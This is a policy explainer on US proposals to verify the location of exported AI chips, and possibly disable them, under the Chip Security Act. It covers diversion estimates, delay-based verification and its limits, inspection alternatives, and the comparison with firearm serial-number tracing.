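# Four regulatory precedents for tracking and remotely disabling AI chips

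## What is proposed for AI chips and how to judge the comparisons

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known maker is Nvidia, an American company. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, administers these restrictions. BIS can refuse a license for a sale to a Chinese buyer, but it has much less control over a chip that an exporter lawfully sells to a company in Malaysia or Singapore and that someone later ships onward. Export officials use the term "diversion" for moving an exported item to a place or user that its authorization does not allow.

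Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed that it should be possible to check American AI chips after they leave the country. Some proposals would also let an authority disable a chip remotely. Supporters and opponents both cite older rules that seem similar. Four areas of regulation are close enough to compare carefully: food inspection, firearm serial numbers, export licensing and telephone interception.

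The debate often confuses three powers that are largely unrelated technically. Locating a chip means that someone other than its holder can confirm where it is, usually only to the level of a country, because the aim is to check whether, for example, a chip licensed for Malaysia is still there. Reporting is a duty to tell an authority something about the chip, such as who holds it or whether someone has tampered with it. Disabling means stopping or slowing the chip, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission it needs to run.

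Tracking, reporting and remote disabling can each exist without the others. A data center operator can run software that shows where its own machines are and tell nobody. A company can count its chips by hand every quarter and send the list to the US government, which is reporting without any tracking technology. A chip that needed a new digital key each month would stop working when the keys stopped, even if nobody knew where it was. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a wrong location reading starts an inquiry while a wrong shutdown order halts somebody's computers. A precedent for locating things is therefore only weak support for disabling them, and a case where disabling went badly is only a weak reason to oppose locating.

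### How much diversion there is

Nobody can count diverted chips directly. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that smugglers moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

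Epoch AI estimated the figure twice, once from each end of the trade. On the export side, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases. In one, the US indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's sites. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25% of diversion has come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, and got a median of roughly 530,000.

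On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of gray-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one handles in a year (204 to 12,000). It used a higher upper limit on chips per vendor for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. After an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors, this gave about 700,000. The published estimate combines this figure with the export-side estimate and gives the export side more weight.

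The two halves of the estimate are less independent than they look, because both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations and some chips probably appear in both. The vendor figures come from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The other main cumulative estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also draws on that earlier work. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two halves also narrows the range. The detection rate is the weakest input. It is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and moving it within its own range changes the total several-fold. The low end looks fairly solid because public allegations alone come close to it, though courts have tested few of them.

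The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent accelerators in data centers in third countries, and a location check would not flag those chips. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Nvidia had said that it had found no evidence of diversion to China, but on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Nvidia nevertheless stopped supplying Megaspeed in June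 2025, after inspections gave it the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes."

So Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens, but they disagree about how much. The Megaspeed episode also shows how much of the checking has fallen to the seller, who loses a customer if that customer fails the checks. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies can hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

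### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal for that oversight is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. Supporters then tried to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

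Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the House defense bill in late June. The House passed that bill in July by 216 to 212, in a vote that Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, described as largely party-line. That month, a news item reposted by Senator Banks's office reported that the Senate's package of changes would include the Act and two related bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

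As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on December 3 to attach all three bills to the defense bill. Bloomberg had reported that the final defense text could come out that same week. But the White House has opposed the bills, according to Semafor, and a year earlier lawmakers left a related measure out of the defense bill at about the same stage. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips (*Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Inclusion looks likely this time, but the wording could still change.

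The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out the Act in full. Its central command goes to the Secretary of Commerce. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary must require every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern." Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, plus any that the Secretary adds. The permitted mechanisms are broader than the phrase suggests:

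- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable, on condition of continuous and secure control over the chips;
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges signals with the chip;
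- anything else, or any combination, that the Secretary determines can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

(The bill calls the company statements "attestations." Engineers use that word for something different, a chip's cryptographic proof of its own identity.)

A final rule that relied entirely on visits and signed statements would satisfy the Act, so the usual description in news coverage, that it is a location-tracking mandate, is only partly right. The Secretary may also set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The Commerce Department, rather than Congress, will therefore make most of the decisions that determine how intrusive or effective the system is.

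The Department could act before the deadlines. If the President signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Time from enactment | What is due | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Commerce starts an assessment of possible mechanisms and their costs | December 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress naming the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
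| One year | Final rule; the requirement takes effect | December 2027 |
| Two years | First assessment of enhanced mechanisms, repeated yearly for three more years | December 2028 |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Commerce may require the enhanced mechanisms | December 2030 for the first assessment |

The central requirement limits the mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the first rule can require only what exists by then, and anything better has to wait for the enhancement stage. The strength of the duty has also changed between versions. The March committee text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable." The June text requires it to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations, so a Secretary could weaken the duty by recommending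 little.

Of the three powers, the June text makes verification mandatory and reporting optional, and it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch. The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. The Secretary may also keep a federal record of chips. The text excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centers. The Secretary can waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Violations count as violations of the Export Control Reform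 Act of 2018 and carry its existing penalties.

### Sponsors, the industry and Nvidia

The sponsors argue that export controls are easy to evade without any follow-up and that the technology for following up exists. Support crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three bills, as do conservative groups including American Compass and Heritage Action, which wrote to House leaders calling them "urgently needed," Semafor reported. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco similarly argues in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the Act would add the means to detect smuggling to rules that already forbid it.

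The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is somewhat weaker evidence because he sponsors the bill and is recalling a private conversation, but Nvidia's later conduct fits it reasonably well.

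Nvidia had opposed remote disabling most firmly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in disabling control is a permanent vulnerability that hostile hackers would find and use, and that governments should not order companies to create one. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia only days before over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, so the post was addressed to customers in China as much as to lawmakers in Washington.

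By contrast, Nvidia has introduced software that could help locate chips. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds," cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. IANS says the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

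Nvidia's new requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers whose machines are connected to the internet, but it is less informative about smugglers. First, it is a company policy, so Nvidia can change it, and the obvious sanction is to stop selling to customers who don't comply. Second, it names only one class of customer. In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company bought its servers from a manufacturer, not Nvidia. Whether the policy would reach such a buyer depends on terms that Nvidia would have to pass down through its resellers. Third, the announcement doesn't show how the software behaves when the person running the machine wants it to give a false answer. A statutory rule could fix the first two problems, but the third is an engineering problem.

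### Who draws the comparisons

Nvidia's own post contains several of the comparisons. Reber noted that some people cite "find my phone" and remote-wipe features as models for chip controls. Advocates use the phone to argue that remote location is ordinary technology that millions of people accept. Reber rejected the comparison because phone owners choose and control those features. To argue that outside control over something a person has bought is intolerable, he compared chip controls to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer later decides that the buyer should not be driving. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, as proof that official access points fail on security grounds. The closest American rule still in force is the 1994 law that requires telephone carriers to build lawful intercept into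 their networks, so that they can deliver communications to the state when authorized.

The firearm comparison is usually implicit. At the December hearing Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," so that the government can tell which country it goes to. Warren did not mention guns, but American law requires a similar system for tracing them, with a unique mark on each gun and records of who received it. That system has decades of results to examine.

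Food regulation is an indirect precedent for AI chips. In May 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for a safety review of AI systems like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs, but he meant approval of AI models before release, which resembles drug approval and has little to do with chips. The part of food law relevant to a chip rule is the power to enter and inspect private facilities. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, draws on nuclear inspections to argue that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a data center can move incriminating equipment before a merely "periodic" audit. The argument does not depend on Rehman's credentials, and it applies to both food plants and data centers.

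A chip rule would be part of export licensing law, so export licensing is more than an analogy, unlike the other precedents. Its record with other goods is direct evidence about the people and offices that would run the new system.

### When a comparison carries weight

An argument from analogy takes a familiar case that has features A and B, finds A in a new case, and infers B. Philosophers understand fairly well when such an argument is reasonable. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. Paul Bartha built on this in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). On his account, the arguer must state what connects A to B in the familiar case and give some reason to think the connection could hold in the new one, with no known difference that would break it. Counting similarities does not support the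 inference. Cass Sunstein's *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993) argues similarly that two legal cases are alike only under a principle that explains the outcome of the first.

Finding a lost phone works because the owner wants it found and leaves the feature on. A chip smuggler wants the chip to stay hidden and the feature off, so phone tracking shows that the technology exists, but not that it would work against an uncooperative holder. Reber's objection also weakens Nvidia's position. If phone tracking is acceptable because it is optional, that defense stopped applying to Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds on November 30.

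The car comparison contains two arguments. The first is that a seller should not control goods after selling them. This applies poorly to licensed exports, where the buyer accepts conditions on use and resale from the start. The second is that once a remote-control mechanism exists, the wrong people could gain control of it. This argument applies fully to chips because it doesn't depend on who owns the product.

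Each precedent can be put to the same four tests, with a question that someone could answer from public records.

| Test | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement reach | Whom does the rule bind after resale or abroad? | Statutes, prosecutions, results of foreign checks |
| Privacy intrusion | What does the authority learn? | Required records, access rules, retention periods |
| Record of abuse | What misuse is documented? | Court rulings, audits, breach investigations |
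| Scope creep | How has coverage grown? | Amendments, agency rules, new uses of old data |

Reach is the first question because chips are diverted after resale and abroad. A system that works only on licensed dealers at home may offer little evidence about whether it would work on a broker in Kuala Lumpur. The privacy question is about content, since a rule can allow tracking a chip to Malaysia while forbidding any monitoring of what its user computes on it.

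The other two tests, documented misuse and growth in coverage, need more care. Strong auditors will document a lot of misuse, and a regime that nobody audits may appear to have none, so a clean record is meaningful only where somebody was in a position to find misuse. Growth in coverage can be legitimate, as when Congress extends a rule after open debate because the original missed an obvious gap. Opponents of chip tracking have more reason to fear the kind where an agency uses data for a purpose other than the one it promised when collecting it. To tell the two apart, a reader can check who made the decision and whether the people it affected had a chance to object.

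## How a chip's location can be checked from afar

Satellite positioning, which phones and cars use, doesn't suit accelerators because nearly all of the controlled ones sit in data centers. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and metal racks and radio interference make reception inside even worse.

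A rooftop antenna might solve the reception problem, but officials would still be relying on equipment that the chip's holder controls, because a GPS receiver works out its own position and reports it. Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration that cost about $200. Brass and Aarne consider lookups based on internet addresses or nearby cell towers insecure for similar reasons.

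Brass and Aarne instead favor delay-based (or ping-based) verification. It times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have traveled. The chip's holder doesn't have to report a position.

### From a timed reply to a distance

A single check has five steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, a short message that nobody could have predicted.
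2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. This is attestation in the engineers' sense. The signature shows which chip answered.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, using its own clock. It repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around the landmark. If several landmarks do this, the chip must be where their circles overlap.
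5. Whoever runs the system compares that area with the site that the holder declared and with the borders of countries where the chip may not go.

The shortest time is the most informative because congestion and detours only add delay. An implementation outline with no named author, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on Brass and Aarne's work of the same title and suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row. Because most accelerators can't run this exchange by themselves, the outline has the ordinary processor in the same machine handle the connection and pass the signed messages along. That processor must not be able to produce the accelerator's signature, or the check would locate only the processor.

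The chip's holder also has to cooperate, because data-center firewalls normally block pings from outside. Brass and Aarne present the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, and say it wouldn't allow an authority to monitor chips unilaterally. A mandatory system therefore needs some consequence when a chip doesn't respond.

Much of the necessary hardware seems to exist already. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary Google cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An IAPS estimate suggests a firmware update could take as little as six months, though some critics of the bill have argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. This matters because the Act's first rule can require only techniques that are feasible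 when it becomes law. Older chips may be a problem, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

### What the arithmetic can settle

The conversion from time to distance is one line:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

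Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the message goes out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum distance. (Brass and Aarne write the formula with the one-way time and don't divide. Anyone who mixes up the two versions will be wrong by a factor of two.)

Suppose a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds. At 200,000 km per second, the signal could have travelled at most 200,000 × 0.008 = 1,600 km there and back, so the chip is within 800 km of the server. The nearest part of mainland China is well over twice as far away, so the chip can't be there.

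The circle also contains all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so the timing result doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. If the license allowed Singapore only, officials would need a much smaller circle, and timing alone could hardly distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait.

Even the easier question is hard to answer near Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 130 km away. A landmark server in the city could rule out China only if the reply arrived in less than about 1.3 milliseconds. The 8-millisecond reply that was enough in Singapore would leave Nanning and Kunming, both in China, inside the circle. A chip that really was in Hanoi might also miss the limit, since indirect routing and the equipment at each end add delay. Putting the server closer to the chip would help. A landmark in the same building could get a reply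 in, say, 0.2 milliseconds, which would place the chip within 20 km. The unsigned outline recommends denser servers near such borders, perhaps supplemented by authenticated satellite signals.

Brass and Aarne worked through two cases using measured internet delays and a landmark in Osaka. For a data center in Tokyo, the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. For one in Shanghai, the time was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka, so this limit is more than three times the actual distance. The result is still correct, but it shows only that the data center could be in China.

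A fast reply can clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow reply proves almost nothing, because internet routes vary too much for a long delay to reliably indicate a long distance. Brass and Aarne cite average round-trip times of about 356 milliseconds from Seoul to Shanghai and 349 milliseconds from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. A rule should treat a slow reply as a reason to check again, not as evidence of smuggling.

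The choice of signal speed is also a policy decision. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km per second. At this speed, the Singapore reply gives a limit of 1,200 km, which still excludes China, but the threshold in Hanoi drops below 0.9 milliseconds. The stricter figure is safer but would fail to clear many chips that are where their owners say they are. After experimenting with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

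A regulator can instead calibrate using real measurements. In the unsigned outline's version, landmarks ping one another across known distances, and engineers fit a curve that about 95% of the readings fall below. This produces smaller areas, but they are statistical estimates rather than physical limits. A European study by Kohls and Diaz, cited in the outline, had a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks, but Europe's networks are probably easier to measure than those along the smuggling routes in Southeast Asia. According to the outline, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

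### CSET's assessment and the cost

The most detailed recent evaluation is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The paper judged physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of remote geolocation on their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only delay-based verification and physical inspection met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

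To compare the two that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Simulation results depend on their assumptions, but a result this uniform at least doesn't depend on one contested number.

CSET recommends a central system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. At first, companies could use any method that meets the criteria, and after this test period BIS could choose to mandate one. The proposal is stricter than the Act, which would accept periodic company statements. Unchecked statements would probably fail CSET's security test.

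CSET's support is also qualified. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and have so far received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial." *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by IAPS researchers Avellar and Grunewald (2026), estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It calls this relatively low compared with chipmakers' profit margins. Spread over a million chips, the upper figure for the servers would be $12.50 per chip per year.

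Transformer reports that IAPS based its range for servers on 100 to 500 of them at roughly $25,000 a year each. Brass and Aarne's original estimate was much lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. They assumed several dozen servers at most, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. A few dozen may be enough to show that chips in Western Europe or Australia are not in China, but the later plan would put servers near the world's major data centers. The phrase "under $1 million" referred to the entire system in 2024 but only to the firmware in 2026.

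The remaining difference between IAPS and CSET probably reflects scope more than arithmetic. The IAPS figures cover firmware and servers. The system CSET recommends also needs staff to record every chip's intended location through each resale, and inspectors to visit when a reading looks wrong. These people are likely to cost more than the firmware and servers, so a drafter who treats $12.5 million as the full cost of enforcement would leave out most of it.

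### Statements, cameras and returned chips

The simplest alternative to network timing is a company's own statement that it still has all its chips. This is cheap and works well enough for a firm with a reputation to protect, but it gives officials no independent evidence.

Auditors can also trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald see this mainly as a way to check that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Documents can be forged, and it isn't practical to follow every resale through a network of small resellers in many countries.

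Video checks come in two forms. A facility can install fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to watch nuclear material. Or an employee can carry a camera through the data center while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as which rack to open, to test whether the video is live. Convincing synthetic video makes any such check less reliable than it would have been a few years ago.

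One proposal is the random return request. BIS would keep a registry of chips, pick serial numbers at random and tell the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it difficult to fetch a chip from another country in time. Officials would examine each chip and send it back, and a missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

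If a holder has diverted a share *f* of its chips and officials request *n* of them, the chance that at least one of the requested chips is missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a tenth of the chips are gone, 22 requests give a 90% chance of detecting the diversion. If only one in a hundred is gone, the same chance requires about 230 requests. The method therefore works well for detecting large-scale diversion but can easily miss a small leak.

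Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on data centers would be small because operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a facility with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, so 22 requests would more than triple the number its staff have to remove. The argument is stronger for a fleet of 100,000. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a substitute chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

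The two 2026 assessments disagree most about returned chips:

| Method | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four criteria, per CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | High | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Random return requests | High | No (as "mail-in inspections") |
| Video checks | Medium | No |
| Export document checks | Low | Not assessed as a separate category |

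The labels may describe slightly different procedures, and a tight deadline could address some of CSET's security concern. Still, the "high" rating alone is not enough reason to adopt return requests, particularly since Avellar and Grunewald list them as new to export control.

In another approach, neighboring systems confirm one another's presence. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that this shows the machines are together, but not where they are. The check could reveal that someone had split up a shipment but not, by itself, that someone had moved the whole cluster.

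### What a location check can miss

Delay-based verification works only when a chip has power and a network connection, so it can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips at that stage: a shell company lawfully imports them into a third country, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. If the buyer in China never connects the chips to a landmark server, the system will show only that they didn't appear where they were expected, in Malaysia for example, and not that they are in China.

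A missing reply is useful only if someone has a list of the chips that should be replying and a date by which they should start. The silence may have an innocent explanation, such as construction delays or a failed component. The rule would need to set how long a chip can stay silent and include a way to record resale and scrapping. This is the practical reason for the central record that CSET wants.

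Network timing can also be manipulated. Slowing replies only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and a rule can reject any reply that takes longer than a set time. Making a chip seem closer than it is would be worse, because it could produce a false pass, but it takes more money and skill. If an adversary controlled some of the landmark servers, those servers' measurements would be worthless, so the servers need a trustworthy operator and good security.

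The check also depends on the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who holds the chips. Brass and Aarne expect even an imperfect system to deter companies that are very afraid of getting caught, and probably also those that would cheat but want to stay hidden. They don't expect it to stop a state that doesn't care about being discovered, although it would raise that state's costs and might occasionally catch it in a mistake.

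Location checks can also raise false alarms about honest holders. If a system checked a million chips every week and gave a wrong result for one in a thousand, it would flag 1,000 chips a week that were where they should be. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore proposes comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious pattern persists.

### What the check reveals about the user

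A successful check shows which chip replied, roughly where it was, and that it was running and connected at the time. A series of checks can also suggest when someone moved it. The signed reply contains only an answer to the challenge, so it does not reveal the data on the chip or what the chip is computing. A server operator could not tell from it whether a customer was training a language model or forecasting the weather.

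The method's poor precision also helps privacy. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, so it can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, though an operator with a registry would already have the declared address.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant hardware in AI chips, describes a version that reveals even less. The chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and does the measuring. It could then prove that it is in an allowed area without disclosing even a rough position. Regulators would have to trust the chip's own measurement, so the hardware would need to be much harder to tamper with.

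A location check also doesn't identify the person using the chip, which is why it misses Chinese companies that rent accelerators abroad.

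## Identifying each chip: the firearm serial number precedent

A reply from a chip in Singapore is useful only if officials know who should have that chip and where it should be. American gun law has dealt with a similar problem since 1968, when the Gun Control Act required manufacturers and importers to put a serial number on every gun and licensed dealers to record each sale. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, uses the numbers and records to trace guns that police recover in criminal investigations.

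### How a gun trace works

No national list connects the serial numbers of ordinary guns to their owners, so ATF has to follow the paperwork from one company to the next. ATF's *Fact Sheet* on its National Tracing Center outlines the process, which in practice goes like this:

1. Police recover a gun and send its serial number and other markings to the center, which may trace guns only for genuine criminal investigations.
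2. The center identifies the manufacturer or importer from the markings and finds out which distributor received the gun.
3. The distributor's records lead to a retail dealer.
4. The dealer looks up the serial number in its log of guns bought and sold, then finds the form that the buyer filled in.
5. The center gives the police the name of that buyer, who is normally the first person to have bought the gun in a shop.

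Many large manufacturers and wholesalers let the center search their sales records online, by serial number only, while the data stays with the company. Dealers that close must send their records to the center within 30 days. The center needed the records of closed dealers to complete 46% of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

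ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Fact Sheet*. It identified a buyer for 79.8% of the guns that police recovered in the United States and submitted for tracing in 2023, up from 74.7% in 2017. The median time between sale and recovery was 2.9 years. A separate ATF page gives a national average of 7.14 years for 2024. The two figures are compatible because a minority of very old guns raises the average without changing the median much.

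Tracing can be very fast in an emergency. ATF (2026) cites the July 2022 shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, where a gunman killed seven people at a parade and left a gun behind. Police had not yet identified him, but a trace gave them the buyer's name, and they arrested him within hours. That shooter had bought the gun himself, which is unusual. In 2022 and 2023, the buyer and the person found with the gun were the same in only about 13% of successful traces. That share rises to about 19% after excluding the 31% of traces in which police recovered the gun without linking it to anyone.

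### Where the chain breaks

Between 2017 and 2021, ATF failed to trace the gun to a buyer in about 23% of 1.9 million requests. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) lists the reasons.

| Why the trace didn't reach a buyer | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Police supplied incomplete or invalid details | 7.2% |
| A licensed company's record was missing | 5.0% |
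| The gun was too old, often from before 1968 | 3.4% |
| Someone had removed the serial number, or it was incomplete | 2.5% |
| The gun had gone to a government body or the military | 1.3% |
| Other | 3.4% |

Wrong details and missing records account for more than half of failed traces. Damaged and incomplete serial numbers account for only about one in nine, even though removing the number is the best-known way to defeat a trace. ATF's laboratory can sometimes identify these guns anyway. Bad record-keeping is also the violation ATF's inspectors find most often at licensed gun businesses. In fiscal 2025, they cited 40,763 failures to keep an accurate, complete and timely log across 8,472 inspections.

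ATF counts a trace as successful once it reaches the retail buyer, so the table omits the most important break in the chain, which is private resale. Federal law doesn't require the buyer or the seller in a private sale to keep a record. Unlicensed private dealers were involved in 40.7% of the trafficking cases that ATF reviewed for 2017 to 2021. Theft also breaks the chain. A national survey, *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024*, estimated that about 200,000 gun owners a year have a gun stolen.

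Theft probably isn't the main explanation, though. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7% of licensed dealers' sales over the 20 years before 2023, but 22% of the guns from that period that police recovered and ATF traced in 2023. Thieves don't choose guns by date of sale, so if they supplied most crime guns, the ages of those guns would be closer to the ages of guns in general. ATF infers that many guns pass to criminals soon after a shop sells them, often through straw purchasers, who buy for someone else.

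Some guns never enter the chain because people assemble them from kits or partly finished parts, and until recently many of these guns had no serial number. Police reported 1,629 such guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to Augusta Free Press' *Gun trafficking report concludes background checks key to saving lives*. The increase is partly due to better reporting, because ATF began training police to recognize privately made guns and submit them for tracing.

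Tracing also works less well across borders. Agencies in 52 countries can submit trace requests, but ATF traced only 36% of the crime guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 to an American buyer. The other 64% may not all be failed traces, because some of those guns may never have passed through an American shop. Even when a trace identifies the buyer, investigators still have to find out who took the gun across the border.

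### Whether tracing reduces trafficking

Researchers have studied what happened when somebody acted on gun trace data, or when Congress restricted access to it. No one has run an experiment in which some cities trace guns and others don't.

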